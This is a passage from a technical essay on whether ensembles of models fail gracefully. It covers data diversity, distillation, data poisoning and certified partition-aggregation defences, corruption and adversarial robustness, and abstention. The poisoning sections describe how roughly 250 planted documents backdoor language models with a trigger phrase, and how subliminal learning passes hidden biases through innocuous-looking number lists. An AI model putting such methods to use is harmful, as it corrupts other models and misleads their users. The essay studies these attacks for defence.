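The best early evidence that training on different data can lead models to make different errors comes from image classifiers. In *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) compared 82 classifiers on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. They paired a common model, ResNet-50, with models trained in increasingly different ways. The closest partner was the same model retrained from a different random start. Others had different settings, a different architecture or a different training objective, and the most distant were trained on a different dataset. At each step, there were more images that only one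 of the two models classified correctly.

Most of the comparisons used models with accuracies between 74 and 78 per cent, so differences in skill cannot explain the trend. ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 76.5 per cent, and ALIGN, the partner whose training differed most from ResNet-50's, had 75.5 per cent. Together they reached 83.4 per cent, making about 29 per cent fewer errors than ResNet-50 alone. Even weaker models could help a strong one if their training was different enough. Combining a model that was 82.9 per cent accurate with others that were all below 78 per cent produced an ensemble that was 86.7 per cent accurate.

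CLIP, which learned from an independently collected dataset, was better at recognising man-made objects, and ResNet-50 was better at recognising nature. Each tended to be more confident on the images that only it got right, so combining their probabilities often selected the correct answer. However, CLIP and ALIGN learned by matching pictures to captions, while ResNet-50 learned from category labels. The pairs of models whose errors overlapped least generally differed in both dataset and training objective, so the experiment cannot show how much of the benefit came from data alone.

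However, in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found that sharing a pretraining run mattered far more to which inputs defeat a language model than sharing a data recipe. Among 150 small models, the correlation in which inputs defeated two models was 0.98 if they shared a pretraining run, 0.81 if they came from separate runs on the same data, and 0.78 if their data recipes differed.

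A data recipe here is a source collection and the rules for filtering it, removing duplicates and mixing its parts. If two recipes count as different data, then changing the data achieves very little, and a developer could get most of the available variety by training twice on the same text. But recipes drawn from web text may not be very different, because a popular encyclopaedia article can appear in many collections and a false claim copied by thousands of sites will survive most filters. The models also had the same architecture and fine-tuning, which would make them more alike whatever their recipe.

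Michaelov and colleagues' results raise the same doubt. Some of their models trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and others on The Pile, which also includes books, scientific papers and computer code. Both groups went through the same phases of learning. They matched the frequencies of single words first, then those of longer and longer phrases. Perhaps any large body of English would produce these phases.

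The evidence from language models shows that filtering the web differently adds little variety. It does not cover sources as different as ImageNet's labels and the captions that ALIGN learned from. An ensemble builder comparing two models' training data should therefore check where the text came from, not only whether the companies prepared it separately.

### Learning from another model

Developers often make small, cheap models by distillation, which means training one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) reports high degrees of distillation in most of the language models it tested, with Claude, Doubao and Gemini among the exceptions. Two companies that have never dealt with each other can therefore sell models distilled from the same teacher.

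Student models trained on one teacher's outputs can be almost interchangeable. In *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026), 20 students trained on the same set of outputs ended up very close to the teacher and to each other. This is an extreme case, because all 20 also started from identical parameters.

Several teachers may pass on less variety of views than expected. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that leading models from different developers often give very similar answers to open-ended questions.

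Learning from the same teacher models does not always make student models alike. *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026) trained small models on either the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* or BabyLM, a collection meant to resemble the language a child encounters. On a test of tracking objects as they are moved around in a text, the two models scored 26.1 and 23.1 per cent, against 20 per cent for guessing. When students also learned from the same pair of teachers, the scores moved apart, to 37.1 and 14.8 per cent. The effect almost disappeared with more training text, so it may not matter for models of a practical size.

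Inspecting a teacher model's output may not reveal what the teacher passes on to a student model. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, instructed a teacher to love a particular animal, actor or politician, and then had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded anything that was not a properly formatted list and trained a student on 10,000 of the rest. One student went on to name Donald Trump in about 78 per cent of its replies about politicians. A control student, whose teacher had no such instruction, named him in 0.06 per cent. In a separate test, a statistical classifier could barely distinguish the lists of a teacher told to love pandas from ordinary ones.

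The effect was strong in a Qwen model, weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral, and some students became less likely to name their teacher's preferred animal. Each student started as a copy of the model its teacher was based on, so the experiment provides little evidence about models with separate origins. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added parameters. Van der Weijden and colleagues used LoRA, so their results cannot show whether the effect occurs without it. But if several members of an ensemble come from the same original model and learned from the same teacher, they could share a bias that no one would find by reading their training data.

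### Models that train on each other's text

Distillation can also happen unintentionally, because models now write much of the web text that later models learn from. Researchers worry that repeating this cycle could cause knowledge collapse, in which models converge on a narrow and inaccurate set of ideas. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether having several different models slows this collapse.

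Hodel and West divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text equally among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model. Each copy trained on its own share and then wrote continuations of passages from it. The researchers pooled and shuffled the continuations, divided them equally again, and used them as the training text for the next round. After each round, they measured the models' perplexity on human-written text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

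The best number of models rose with the number of rounds in the cycle and, in these tests, with the size of the models. A single model had the lowest average perplexity over the first two or three rounds, because it had the most human text to learn from at the start, but it then deteriorated quickly. Over ten rounds, four models did best. With models almost three times as large, 16 did best, though Hodel and West tried no more than 16, so the optimum could be higher.

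Dividing the text among the models makes them different, but it also gives each one less to train on, which is itself an advantage once the text has become poor. A further test separated these effects by giving each model the same amount of text. Two models trained on different halves did better than two trained on the same half. A pair from two model families also did better than a pair from one. Replacing a tenth of the machine-written text with human text in each round helped the single model most, which narrowed its gap with the ensembles but hardly changed the best number of models.

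Hodel and West's experiment concerns the training data for future ensembles. If one model produces most of the text its successors are trained on, they can all end up with its errors. The experiment does not show that a vote among the models would be more accurate, because Hodel and West averaged the scores of models they tested separately.

### Planted examples

Data poisoning is the planting of harmful examples in training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attack's success depends on the number of planted documents. Researchers had long assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the data, which would be impractical for a large model.

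In one study, researchers trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text containing 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make a model write gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. One hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every size. The largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of their training text. In fine-tuning, too, the number of planted examples mattered much more than their share. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a similar attack.

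Mixing large and small models would therefore give an ensemble little protection from planted documents they all trained on. Splitting the data among the models might give more. Suppose a collection contains 250 planted documents. Splitting it at random among five models would give each about 50 of them instead of all 250, and 50 is probably too few for the attack to work. The attacker would then need to plant about 1,250 documents to affect all five models, or about 750 if they could direct them to three, a majority.

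### A vote that planted examples cannot change

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) turned this idea into a mathematical guarantee. The method divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each part and takes a vote. The guarantee holds even if a single planted example gives the attacker complete control of any model that trains on it.

Suppose 51 models vote on a picture of a road sign, and "stop" beats "speed limit" by 36 to 15. One planted example reaches one model and can at worst change its vote, making the result 35 to 16. After ten planted examples the result is at worst 26 to 25, and "stop" still wins. An eleventh could reverse it. Apart from an adjustment for ties, the number of planted examples that cannot change the answer is

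guarantee = (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2

rounded down. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it removes the example from one part and may add the altered version to another. The same vote is therefore safe from only five alterations.

Levine and Feizi divide the data by calculating each example's part from its own content. For a picture, they add up the brightness values of its pixels and take the remainder after dividing by the number of models. Adding one picture then leaves all the others where they were. If the method assigned examples to the parts in turn, one extra example near the start would move all the later ones into different parts and could change every model.

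The guarantee weakens quickly when models share training data. If each example reaches three of the 51 models, three planted examples can change nine votes, leaving the result at 27 to 24. A fourth could change three more and reverse the outcome, so the guarantee falls from ten planted examples to three. If all 51 models train on the same data, one planted example could in principle change every vote, so there is no guarantee.

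That comparison keeps the number of models at 51. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, instead increase the number of models in proportion to how many each example reaches. With 153 models and each example reaching three, a vote of 108 to 45 is again safe from at least ten planted examples. It may be safe from more, because some of the models an example reaches may already be voting for the runner-up and so can't be switched to it. On three image datasets, this method increased the share of test images with a given guarantee by up to 3 to 5 percentage points, with no loss of accuracy.

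There may be little room for further improvement. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a limit on how much poisoning any method can withstand. If the conjecture is true and the ensemble members learn from data as efficiently as possible, both versions of partition aggregation are within a constant factor of that limit.

### The cost of separate data

Dividing the data leaves each model with less to learn from. The table gives Levine and Feizi's results for handwritten digits and for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. The last column shows how many training images can be added or removed with half of the test images still certain to be classified correctly.

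| Task | Models | Training images per model | Average model | Vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Digits | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Photographs | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| Photographs | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| Photographs | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

Digits can be learned from a few dozen examples, so the loss of accuracy is small. Models that were each right only half the time were right 93 per cent of the time when they voted together, partly because their wrong answers were spread over nine digits. The loss is severe for photographs. Going from 50 models to 250 even weakened the guarantee, because less accurate models produce narrower voting margins. With 1,000 models, the vote was right on fewer than half of the test images to begin with.

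Most of this loss disappears if the members can safely share some of their data, since sharing is harmful only to the extent that the data might be wrong. Suppose an attacker can change the labels on the photographs but not the photographs themselves. All the members can then learn what photographs look like from the whole collection, and only the labels need to be divided among them. A vote of 50 models trained this way was right on 90.9 per cent of the photographs, and half of the test images were safe from 25 changed labels. With 1,000 models, accuracy fell only to 89.0 per cent, and half of the test images were safe from 392 changed labels.

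Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, applied partition aggregation to language models. They fine-tuned 500 copies of a one-billion-parameter model to choose the right software tool for a request, training each copy on a separate set of 100 examples from a total of 50,000. The ensemble's vote was right 67 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for the model before fine-tuning. For a typical request, an attacker would have to corrupt at least 249 examples to make the ensemble choose a different tool. The maximum for 500 models is 250, so the members must have been almost unanimous.

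The guarantee is only that the answer will not change, so it can hold for a wrong answer as well as a right one. Running the 500 models one after another on a single processor took 150 seconds per answer instead of 0.3, although running them in parallel would avoid the delay. More importantly, all 500 started from the same pretrained model. The guarantee covers the fine-tuning examples, but a falsehood or planted document in the pretraining text would reach every model. Extending the guarantee to pretraining would mean training hundreds of language models from scratch, each on a small fraction of the text.

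The guarantee also understates how well a vote resists real attacks. In another test, Ghitu and Wicker corrupted a tenth of the fine-tuning data, far more than any guarantee covers, to steer models' replies towards a chosen subject. In the case where the attack worked best on a single model, it succeeded 49 per cent of the time, but only 6 per cent against a vote of 20 models. Souly and colleagues' results suggest that this is because each member had seen only about a twentieth as many corrupt examples as the single model, even though a tenth of its data was still corrupt.

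### Keeping only what the sources agree on

Separate data can also help when the goal is a single model. Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, start with several datasets for the same task, such as ones bought from different suppliers, and fine-tune one model on each. The models then write training text together, and a fresh model learns from it. In the simplest version, each possible next word gets the lowest probability that any of the models gives it, and the results are rescaled to add up to one. If three models give a word a probability of 0.5 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the word gets 0.01 before rescaling, so a single clean source can block a flaw that all the others share.

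Narang and colleagues tested a related rule, which keeps only the changes that fine-tuning made to every model. Four models learned to recognise what a user wants, and one, two or three of them also trained on bad medical advice. The resulting model gave bad advice in 2.5 to 5 per cent of its replies to medical questions, even when three of the four models had trained on bad advice.

Requiring unanimity also removes useful behaviour that one source lacks. When three of four sources taught models to end their replies with a joke, the combined models produced no jokes in 128 replies. Requiring only three sources to agree brought the jokes back in 104 replies. But the same relaxed rule let bad medical advice through once enough sources contained it. Of 80 replies, 1 was bad with one bad source, 13 with two, and 36 with three.

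Narang and colleagues note that agreement measures how many sources support a claim, not whether the claim is correct. One person could fake agreement by posing as several suppliers, and suppliers could agree by accident if they all copied the same website.

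## Ensembles under unfamiliar and hostile inputs

Most of the results so far come from questions or images much like those the developers built the models to handle. The test of slow decline concerns how ensembles perform as inputs become less familiar. Inputs can change by chance, as when fog obscures a road sign, or because someone alters an image to cause a mistake. Ensembles help a good deal with chance changes but much less with deliberate ones.

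### Damaging images by degrees

Researchers use corruption benchmarks to measure the slow decline of image classifiers as images get worse. They apply the same kind of damage, such as blur, fog or noise, to every image in a standard test set, and repeat the test at increasing strengths. The best-known benchmark, ImageNet-C, has five levels of severity for each kind of damage.

The usual ensemble in this research is a deep ensemble, a set of copies of one network trained separately on the same data from different random starts. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) proposed it as a way to estimate the uncertainty in a network's predictions.

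A single network tested in *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (2025) correctly classified 70.4 per cent of ImageNet-C images at the mildest level of corruption. Its accuracy at the next four levels was 63.3, 56.6, 45.1 and 32.0 per cent, with the largest drop, 13 points, between the last two. A deep ensemble averaged 57.1 per cent over the five levels, compared with 53.5 per cent for the single network. This gain isn't evidence that the ensemble's accuracy declined more slowly, because it could have gained the same few points at every level.

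Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) made the first large comparison in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*. They damaged images in 16 ways at five strengths and tested ensembles of ten networks against several ways of improving a single network. The ensembles were the most accurate on damaged images and also the best calibrated when the damage was more severe. A well-calibrated model is right about as often as its confidence suggests, for example on 80 per cent of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.8. The table shows the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points. The recalibrated network is a single network whose confidence the researchers adjusted using undamaged images.

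| Images | Single network | Recalibrated network | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, median corruption | 12.7 | 4.9 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10, upper quartile | 28.8 | 18.0 | 11.0 |
| ImageNet, median corruption | 10.2 | 7.2 | 3.2 |
| ImageNet, upper quartile | 16.4 | 12.9 | 5.3 |

Recalibration worked well on mildly corrupted inputs but lost much of its benefit on severely corrupted ones. The ensemble also got worse, but more slowly. Between the lower and upper quartiles of the CIFAR-10 corruptions, the Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probabilities) rose by 0.41 for the ensemble and 0.50 for the single network. Five members were enough to get most of the ensemble's benefit.

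Other methods sometimes outperformed the ensemble. On shifted images of handwritten digits, a method that learns a range of values for each parameter did better. On advertisement-click data, a single network that randomly switches off parts of itself had a better Brier score than the ensemble once Ovadia and colleagues had scrambled more than 60 per cent of the categories.

### Whether one larger network does as well

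Ten networks cost ten times as much to run as one, so a developer could spend the same money on a larger network instead. Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters (pattern detectors) in each layer of a network. On moderately and severely damaged images, the wider network was neither more accurate nor better calibrated than the original, which suggested that the ensemble's advantage did not come from size alone.

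Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) reached a different conclusion in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*. They started from an earlier finding that a single network's accuracy on familiar images largely predicts its accuracy on unfamiliar ones. Suppose that networks scoring 90 per cent on familiar images typically score 70 per cent on unfamiliar ones, and that those scoring 92 per cent typically score 74 per cent. If an ensemble of the 90 per cent networks scores 92 per cent on familiar images, it must score above 74 per cent on unfamiliar ones to show that having several members gives extra protection.

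The ensembles did no better than predicted. Abe and colleagues fitted separate trend lines to single networks and to ensembles of four, and the coefficients differed by at most 1 per cent. Ensembles of different architectures gave no extra protection either. In one comparison, an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks and a single wider network matched in Brier score on both the original CIFAR-10 test images and a newly collected set. The ensemble and the wider network also tended to improve on the same images, with a correlation of 0.81 on the original set and 0.76 on the new one.

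The two studies can be reconciled. Ovadia and colleagues' wider network may have been too small to match the ensemble, because doubling the filters roughly quadruples a network's parameters, while an ensemble of ten has ten times as many. Abe and colleagues show only that a suitable single network can match an ensemble, which doesn't mean that every larger network will. They add that training such a network is not always straightforward, and that an ensemble remains a reliable way to improve on its members.

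Networks with similar accuracy on clean images can differ widely on corrupted ones. Rosales, Munoz and Paulitsch (2023), in *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity*, compared 12 networks on images corrupted with a pattern of lines. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 75.9 to 35.0 per cent, while an EfficientNet's fell only from 74.8 to 51.1 per cent. Two much more accurate networks scored within half a point of each other on clean images, but one kept 64.1 per cent on the corrupted images and the other 51.9. These differences are several times larger than the average gain from a deep ensemble on ImageNet-C, so a developer worried about this kind of damage might gain more by choosing a more robust architecture than by running several copies of a less robust one.

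### Language models on a changing mix of questions

Language models also lose accuracy when the wording of a question changes. *Brittlebench* (2026) altered and padded prompts and found that leading commercial models lose about as many points as open-weight ones, though they are more accurate overall.

Averaging gives some protection against this. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a guarantee for models that average their next-word probabilities with fixed weights. When the input changes, the ensemble's probabilities move no further than its members' do on average. Suppose a rewording changes three members' probabilities of "yes" by +0.3, +0.1 and −0.1. The members move by 0.17 on average, but the ensemble moves by only 0.1 because some of the changes cancel. If all three probabilities rise by 0.3, nothing cancels and the ensemble also moves by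 0.3. The guarantee compares the ensemble only with the average of its members, so the steadiest member could still move less than the ensemble.

Ensembles can also do badly on familiar questions if the mix of questions changes. Cetinkaya, Agirman and Tekin (2026), in *Robust Satisficing Ensemble*, used eight open-weight language models to sort film reviews into five grades, from very negative to very positive. They gradually increased the share of reviews from the grade on which the models did worst on average, until the test contained no others. On that grade, a majority vote was right only 25.3 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. On a similar test that sorted questions by type, the vote was right 60.8 per cent of the time on the hardest type.

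Cetinkaya and colleagues then looked for weights that would make an average of the models' probabilities decline more slowly. They define an ensemble's fragility as the smallest number *κ* for which

expected loss ≤ *τ* + *κ* × (distance of the new mix from the old)

holds for every possible mix. The loss is the Brier score, and *τ* is the loss that the user is willing to accept on the ordinary mix. The fragility *κ* therefore limits how fast performance can fall as the mix changes, which makes it a direct measure of slow decline. Their method finds the mix that is most damaging for the current weights, adjusts the weights to do better on it, and repeats.

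| Extra weight on the hardest grade | Weights chosen for the ordinary mix | Weights chosen for low fragility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.9% | 48.0% |
| 45% | 41.7% | 42.5% |
| 80% | 33.1% | 38.4% |
| 100% | 28.3% | 36.3% |

The decline is close to a straight line in both columns because the test only blends two sets of reviews. Choosing the weights for low fragility makes the line less steep, reducing the total loss from about 25 points to 12. It also lowers the score on the ordinary mix by 5 points, much as a carbon–glass hybrid loses some performance under ordinary conditions in exchange for a slower decline. The two sets of weights perform equally well when the extra weight on the hardest grade is a little under 40 per cent.

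The ensemble's gain over its best member was smaller. Averaged over all the mixes, the ensemble with low-fragility weights scored 40.3 per cent on film reviews, while the best single model scored 39.9. The gap was wider on question types, where the ensemble scored 74.1 per cent and the best model 71.3. When Cetinkaya and colleagues chose weights using news headlines from 2012 to 2015 and tested them on headlines from the next three years, the ensemble scored 78.8 per cent and the best model 78.2.

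### Pushing the members apart

If separately trained members still make the same mistakes, one remedy is to train them to disagree, usually by adding a term to the training objective that rewards members for giving different probabilities. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, tested four such terms on nearly 600 ensembles. Rewarding disagreement improved 73 per cent of the 86 ensembles of small networks, but it worsened 61 per cent of the 134 ensembles of large networks and had no significant effect on another 29 per cent. On ImageNet, the strongest reward lowered the accuracy of three large networks from 71.5 to 70.2 per cent.

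This happens because large networks are usually right and confident. Suppose three members each give the correct label a probability of 0.98. Those probabilities can hardly rise, so the members can disagree only if at least one becomes less sure of the right answer. If one drops to 0.60, the average falls to 0.85. Small networks have more doubtful cases, where disagreement can help. If three members each give the correct label 0.45 and a wrong one 0.55, raising one member's probability for the correct label to 0.75 lifts the average to 0.55 and makes the ensemble's answer right.

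A training method cannot increase disagreement only in the cases where it would help, because that would require knowing in advance which predictions will be wrong. Abe and colleagues found that an ordinary ensemble would have correctly classified most of the images on which their methods had increased disagreement the most. Large networks that predict quantities do not have this problem, because an estimate that is too high can cancel one that is too low.

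Members with different architectures can also differ without any special training. In the same study, ensembles of mixed architectures did slightly better than uniform ones whose members were equally good on average. But the best ensembles combined the strongest networks, which made very similar predictions. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues got their larger gains from models trained on different datasets, a difference that a reward for disagreement cannot produce.

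Rosales and colleagues found much the same with images. They formed all 364 possible groups of three from 14 networks of varied design. With majority voting, most groups were less accurate than their best member. Averaging the networks' scores worked better. On corrupted images, an ensemble's gain over its best member depended more on how accurate its members were than on how much they disagreed. Training three copies of ResNet-50 to disagree did not make them more resistant to corruption. A different training objective, which combined the ensemble's accuracy with each member's, helped on three of the four corruptions.

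Some methods make ensemble members differ in subtler ways. In *Exploring new ways*, Wald, Ulrich and colleagues (2023) trained networks one after another and penalised each for processing images internally as the earlier ones did, but left their final predictions free to agree. This reduced a measure of shared errors from about 52 per cent to between 44 and 49 per cent, with little loss of accuracy in the individual networks. However, the accuracy of the best ensemble of five rose only from 95.9 to 96.1 per cent. In *Perturb and Correct*, Quint (2026) makes several versions of one trained network by disturbing its internal parameters and then correcting the next layer. The versions can differ on unfamiliar data but still agree on familiar data, which avoids spoiling confident, correct answers.

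Diversity can also improve calibration while reducing accuracy. *ST-LoRA* (2026) tested ensembles that outline crops in photographs. Ensembles whose members had each trained on differently altered images were much better calibrated under unfamiliar conditions than uniform ensembles, but less accurate.

### False diversity

Training an ensemble's members jointly to make their average as accurate as possible, with no reward for disagreement, can work worse than training them separately. *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods on ImageNet with eight kinds of network. Joint training scored lower every time, by 4 to 14 percentage points. Five copies of ResNet-18, for example, scored 62.7 per cent when trained jointly and 68.1 per cent when trained separately.

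Krogh and Vedelsby's rule for averages helps explain the failure. Suppose the true temperature is 20 degrees and two models both estimate 21. The squared error of their average is 1, and their disagreement is 0. Now suppose one model adds 10 degrees to every estimate and the other subtracts 10. They predict 31 and 11, so their average is still 21, but their disagreement has risen to 100. The ensemble is now very diverse by the usual measure, but its estimate is no more accurate. Jeffares and colleagues call this learner collusion. Joint training permits it because the objective depends only on the average, so the members' individual errors can grow as long as they cancel.

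On four datasets with numerical answers, about half of the disagreement in jointly trained ensembles disappeared when the researchers removed each member's constant bias. Errors that cancelled on the training data cancelled less well on new data. The members had also come to depend on each other. In the example, losing the model that predicts 11 raises the ensemble's error from 1 degree to 11. When Jeffares and colleagues removed members at random, performance fell far more in the jointly trained ensembles than in the others. Joint training therefore removes one of the clearest advantages an ensemble has over a bundle of fibres, which is that the remaining members can work as well as before when one fails.

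### Why one altered image fools many classifiers

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. For images, researchers usually limit how much each pixel can change. A common limit is 8 steps on a brightness scale of 255, about 3 per cent, which people barely notice. Robust accuracy is the share of test images a classifier still gets right after testers have altered each one as harmfully as they can within the limit.

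*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that nearly all models without special training score below 10 per cent on this measure under AutoAttack, a standard test, although critics object that its alterations are easy to detect. A change too small to matter to a person is enough to make a good classifier almost useless, whereas the networks given corrupted images lost accuracy over several steps.

An image made to fool one classifier often fools others too, which is called transfer. Christian Szegedy and colleagues noticed this in 2013, even between networks trained on separate halves of a dataset. One explanation is that classifiers rely partly on faint patterns that people do not see. A fine texture that is slightly more common in pictures of cats than of dogs would be a useful clue for any network, like the grass in the photographs of cows. Someone who adds a little of that texture to a picture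 of a dog can mislead every network that relies on it.

Andrew Ilyas and colleagues provided evidence for this account in 2019. They altered images so that the faint patterns indicated one label and the visible content another, then trained a new network on them using the labels that matched the patterns. Nearly all the labels looked wrong to a person, but the network still classified ordinary images far better than chance, so the patterns must carry real information. This makes transfer hard to prevent, because the members' shared weakness also contributes to their accuracy.

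In a composite, a crack has to start again at each fibre or layer. A transferable adversarial image is more like a single crack already running through every member of the ensemble, because they all receive the same altered image.

### Ensemble defences and their re-evaluation

Early ensemble defences tried to give the members different weaknesses. Wald and colleagues describe a 2019 defence by Pang and colleagues that trained several networks together to give different probabilities to the wrong labels. If the members disagree about which wrong label is most likely, an attacker should find it harder to push them all towards the same one. The method appeared to improve robust accuracy.

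In 2020, Florian Tramèr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues re-examined 13 published defences, including this one and two others based on ensembles, and got round all 13. The original tests had mostly failed to find existing harmful images. A defence can make such images harder to find without making them rarer, and a weak search will then overstate its robust accuracy.

Later designs aimed to reduce transfer directly. DVERGE, from 2020, identifies the faint patterns that mislead each member and trains the other members to respond to them differently. Images made to fool an outside model then fooled the ensemble less often, and adding members increased the protection. But an attacker who knows every member can look for a change that affects the whole ensemble, without relying on transfer. The designers also combined DVERGE with adversarial training, in which a network learns from altered images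 with the correct labels.

A 2024 design built an ensemble inside one network by combining predictions from its layers at several image resolutions. Without adversarial training, its robust accuracy was initially measured at 48 per cent on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. Within months, a stronger evaluation found it was below 15 per cent. In the same year, a single large network with adversarial training reached about 74 per cent on the easier CIFAR-10, under a limit of 8 steps. By this measure, the most dependable gains have come from making individual models more robust.

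Work on models that answer questions about images gives the same priority to robust components. These models use an encoder to turn the image into numbers for a language model, and some have two encoders. *Towards Adversarially Robust Vision-Language Models* (2024) tested what happens when one encoder receives an altered image and the other receives the original. The caption quality score fell from 113.8 to 10.7. With a different second encoder, it fell from 125.9 to 35.3. The choice of second encoder affected the result, but the encoder with the original image didn't prevent a large drop in either case. The language model processes both encoders' outputs together, with no voting step to discard the bad one.

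Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, found that adversarial training made an ordinary multimodal language model worse on both clean and altered images. It helped only when the model started with a robust encoder. Randomly changing incoming images raised an ordinary model's performance from near zero to about the level of the robust ones, but the attacker in that test did not know about the random changes. The re-evaluations of earlier defences are a reason for caution until someone tests this one against an attacker who does.

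### Random and chosen loads

Corruption tests and hostile inputs give different results because the effect of random damage depends on how common the members' shared errors are, while an adversary needs to find only one such error.

Suppose that one in a thousand possible small changes to a picture misleads a majority of an ensemble. Random damage of that size causes a mistake once in a thousand pictures, but an adversary who can try 5,000 random changes on the same picture has a 99.3 per cent chance of finding a harmful one. If additional members make such changes ten times rarer, random damage causes a tenth as many mistakes, but the adversary needs only ten times as many tries for the same chance of success. An adversary who knows how the members work can search much more efficiently.

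The film reviews in Cetinkaya and colleagues' study fall between unfamiliar and hostile inputs. The reviews were unaltered, but the researchers chose the grade on which the models were weakest on average, and that was enough to bring the accuracy of a majority vote close to chance.

Separate training data gives an ensemble a guarantee against planted examples, because each example reaches only one member. The same method can't protect against a hostile question, because every member has to see it. Clegg's composite laminate has a similar limitation. It stops cracks that run across its layers, but someone who could choose where to start a crack would start it along the graphite.

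## Disagreement between models as a warning

The test of advance warning matters because a wrong answer does less harm if someone knows to doubt it. Damage inside a composite can give warning before the material breaks. In an ensemble, disagreement among the members is the obvious candidate for a warning signal.

### How a composite shows damage

An ordinary carbon–epoxy bar gives almost no warning before it breaks. Pseudo-ductile composites give more because, as Wisnom and colleagues point out, they lose stiffness or develop visible marks when stretched past their limit, but still carry load. An inspector could check for lost stiffness by hanging the same weight from a strip every year. If the strip used to stretch by 1 mm and now stretches by 1.2 mm, it has lost about a sixth of its stiffness, so some of its fibres have probably broken.

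Carbon fibres also make a noise when they break, which sensors can pick up. The submersible Titan, whose hull was a carbon-fibre cylinder with a titanium dome at each end, depended on this. It imploded on 18 June 2023 on its way down to the wreck of the Titanic, killing all five people on board. The operator, OceanGate, had never established how many dives the hull could survive, so it relied on eight sound sensors and 16 strain gauges to reveal damage.

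In July 2022, eleven months before the implosion, people on board heard a loud bang as Titan came up from its 80th dive. The official US investigation, the NTSB's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025), describes a burst of sound and a jump in strain at about the same time. On the next dives, the strain near the surface no longer rose in proportion to depth. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169* gives figures for a gauge at the top of the hull. On a dive in August 2021, strain rose 21 per cent faster over the first 300 metres than over the whole dive. On a dive four days after the bang, it rose 98 per cent faster. Further down, the readings looked normal, probably because the water pressed the damaged layers together again.

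OceanGate had these measurements but plotted them against time, which made it hard to compare one dive with another. The NTSB found the change by plotting strain against depth. It concluded that layers of the hull had probably separated and that OceanGate needed to take Titan out of service at once. But the Canadian board could not determine whether the bang was connected with the changed readings, because OceanGate never inspected the hull thoroughly afterwards. Titan made two more dives to the depth of the Titanic that month.

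The live warning system on board had other weaknesses. It counted loud sounds during each dive, and the pilots understood that they had to turn back if the count reached a red level. It had no audible alarm, and its sensors also picked up unrelated noises, such as a tool dropped on deck. A dead sensor showed no data, which the crew could not distinguish from a quiet hull. OceanGate had based the warning levels on models and an earlier hull made by a different process. The sounds after the bang never triggered an alert. Even a red reading might have come too late, because the Transportation Safety Board of Canada estimates that surfacing from that depth and getting everyone out took more than three and a half hours.

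Both a signal like this and a split vote among the models are useful only if tests have established what they mean and someone is required to act on them.

### When an ensemble declines to answer

A voting rule can require a minimum number of members to agree, and otherwise give no answer or pass the question to a person. Researchers call withholding an answer in this way abstention. Coverage is the share of questions the ensemble answers, and the error among answered questions is the share of those answers that are wrong. If an ensemble answers 800 of 1,000 questions and gets 40 wrong, its coverage is 80 per cent and its error among answered questions is 5 per cent.

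The table compares two rules for five models that each get 10 per cent of 1,000 yes-or-no questions wrong. It uses the three patterns of error from the earlier voting examples. With only two possible answers, at least three of the five models always agree, so the three-of-five rule is an ordinary majority vote and gives an answer to every question.

| Pattern of errors | Members that must agree | Right | Wrong | Withheld | Coverage | Error among answered |
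|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3 of 5 | 991 | 9 | 0 | 100% | 0.9% |
| Independent | 5 of 5 | 590 | 0 | 410 | 59% | almost 0 |
| 5% of questions mislead each model 60% of the time | 3 of 5 | 962 | 38 | 0 | 100% | 3.8% |
| 5% of questions mislead each model 60% of the time | 5 of 5 | 648 | 4 | 348 | 65% | 0.6% |
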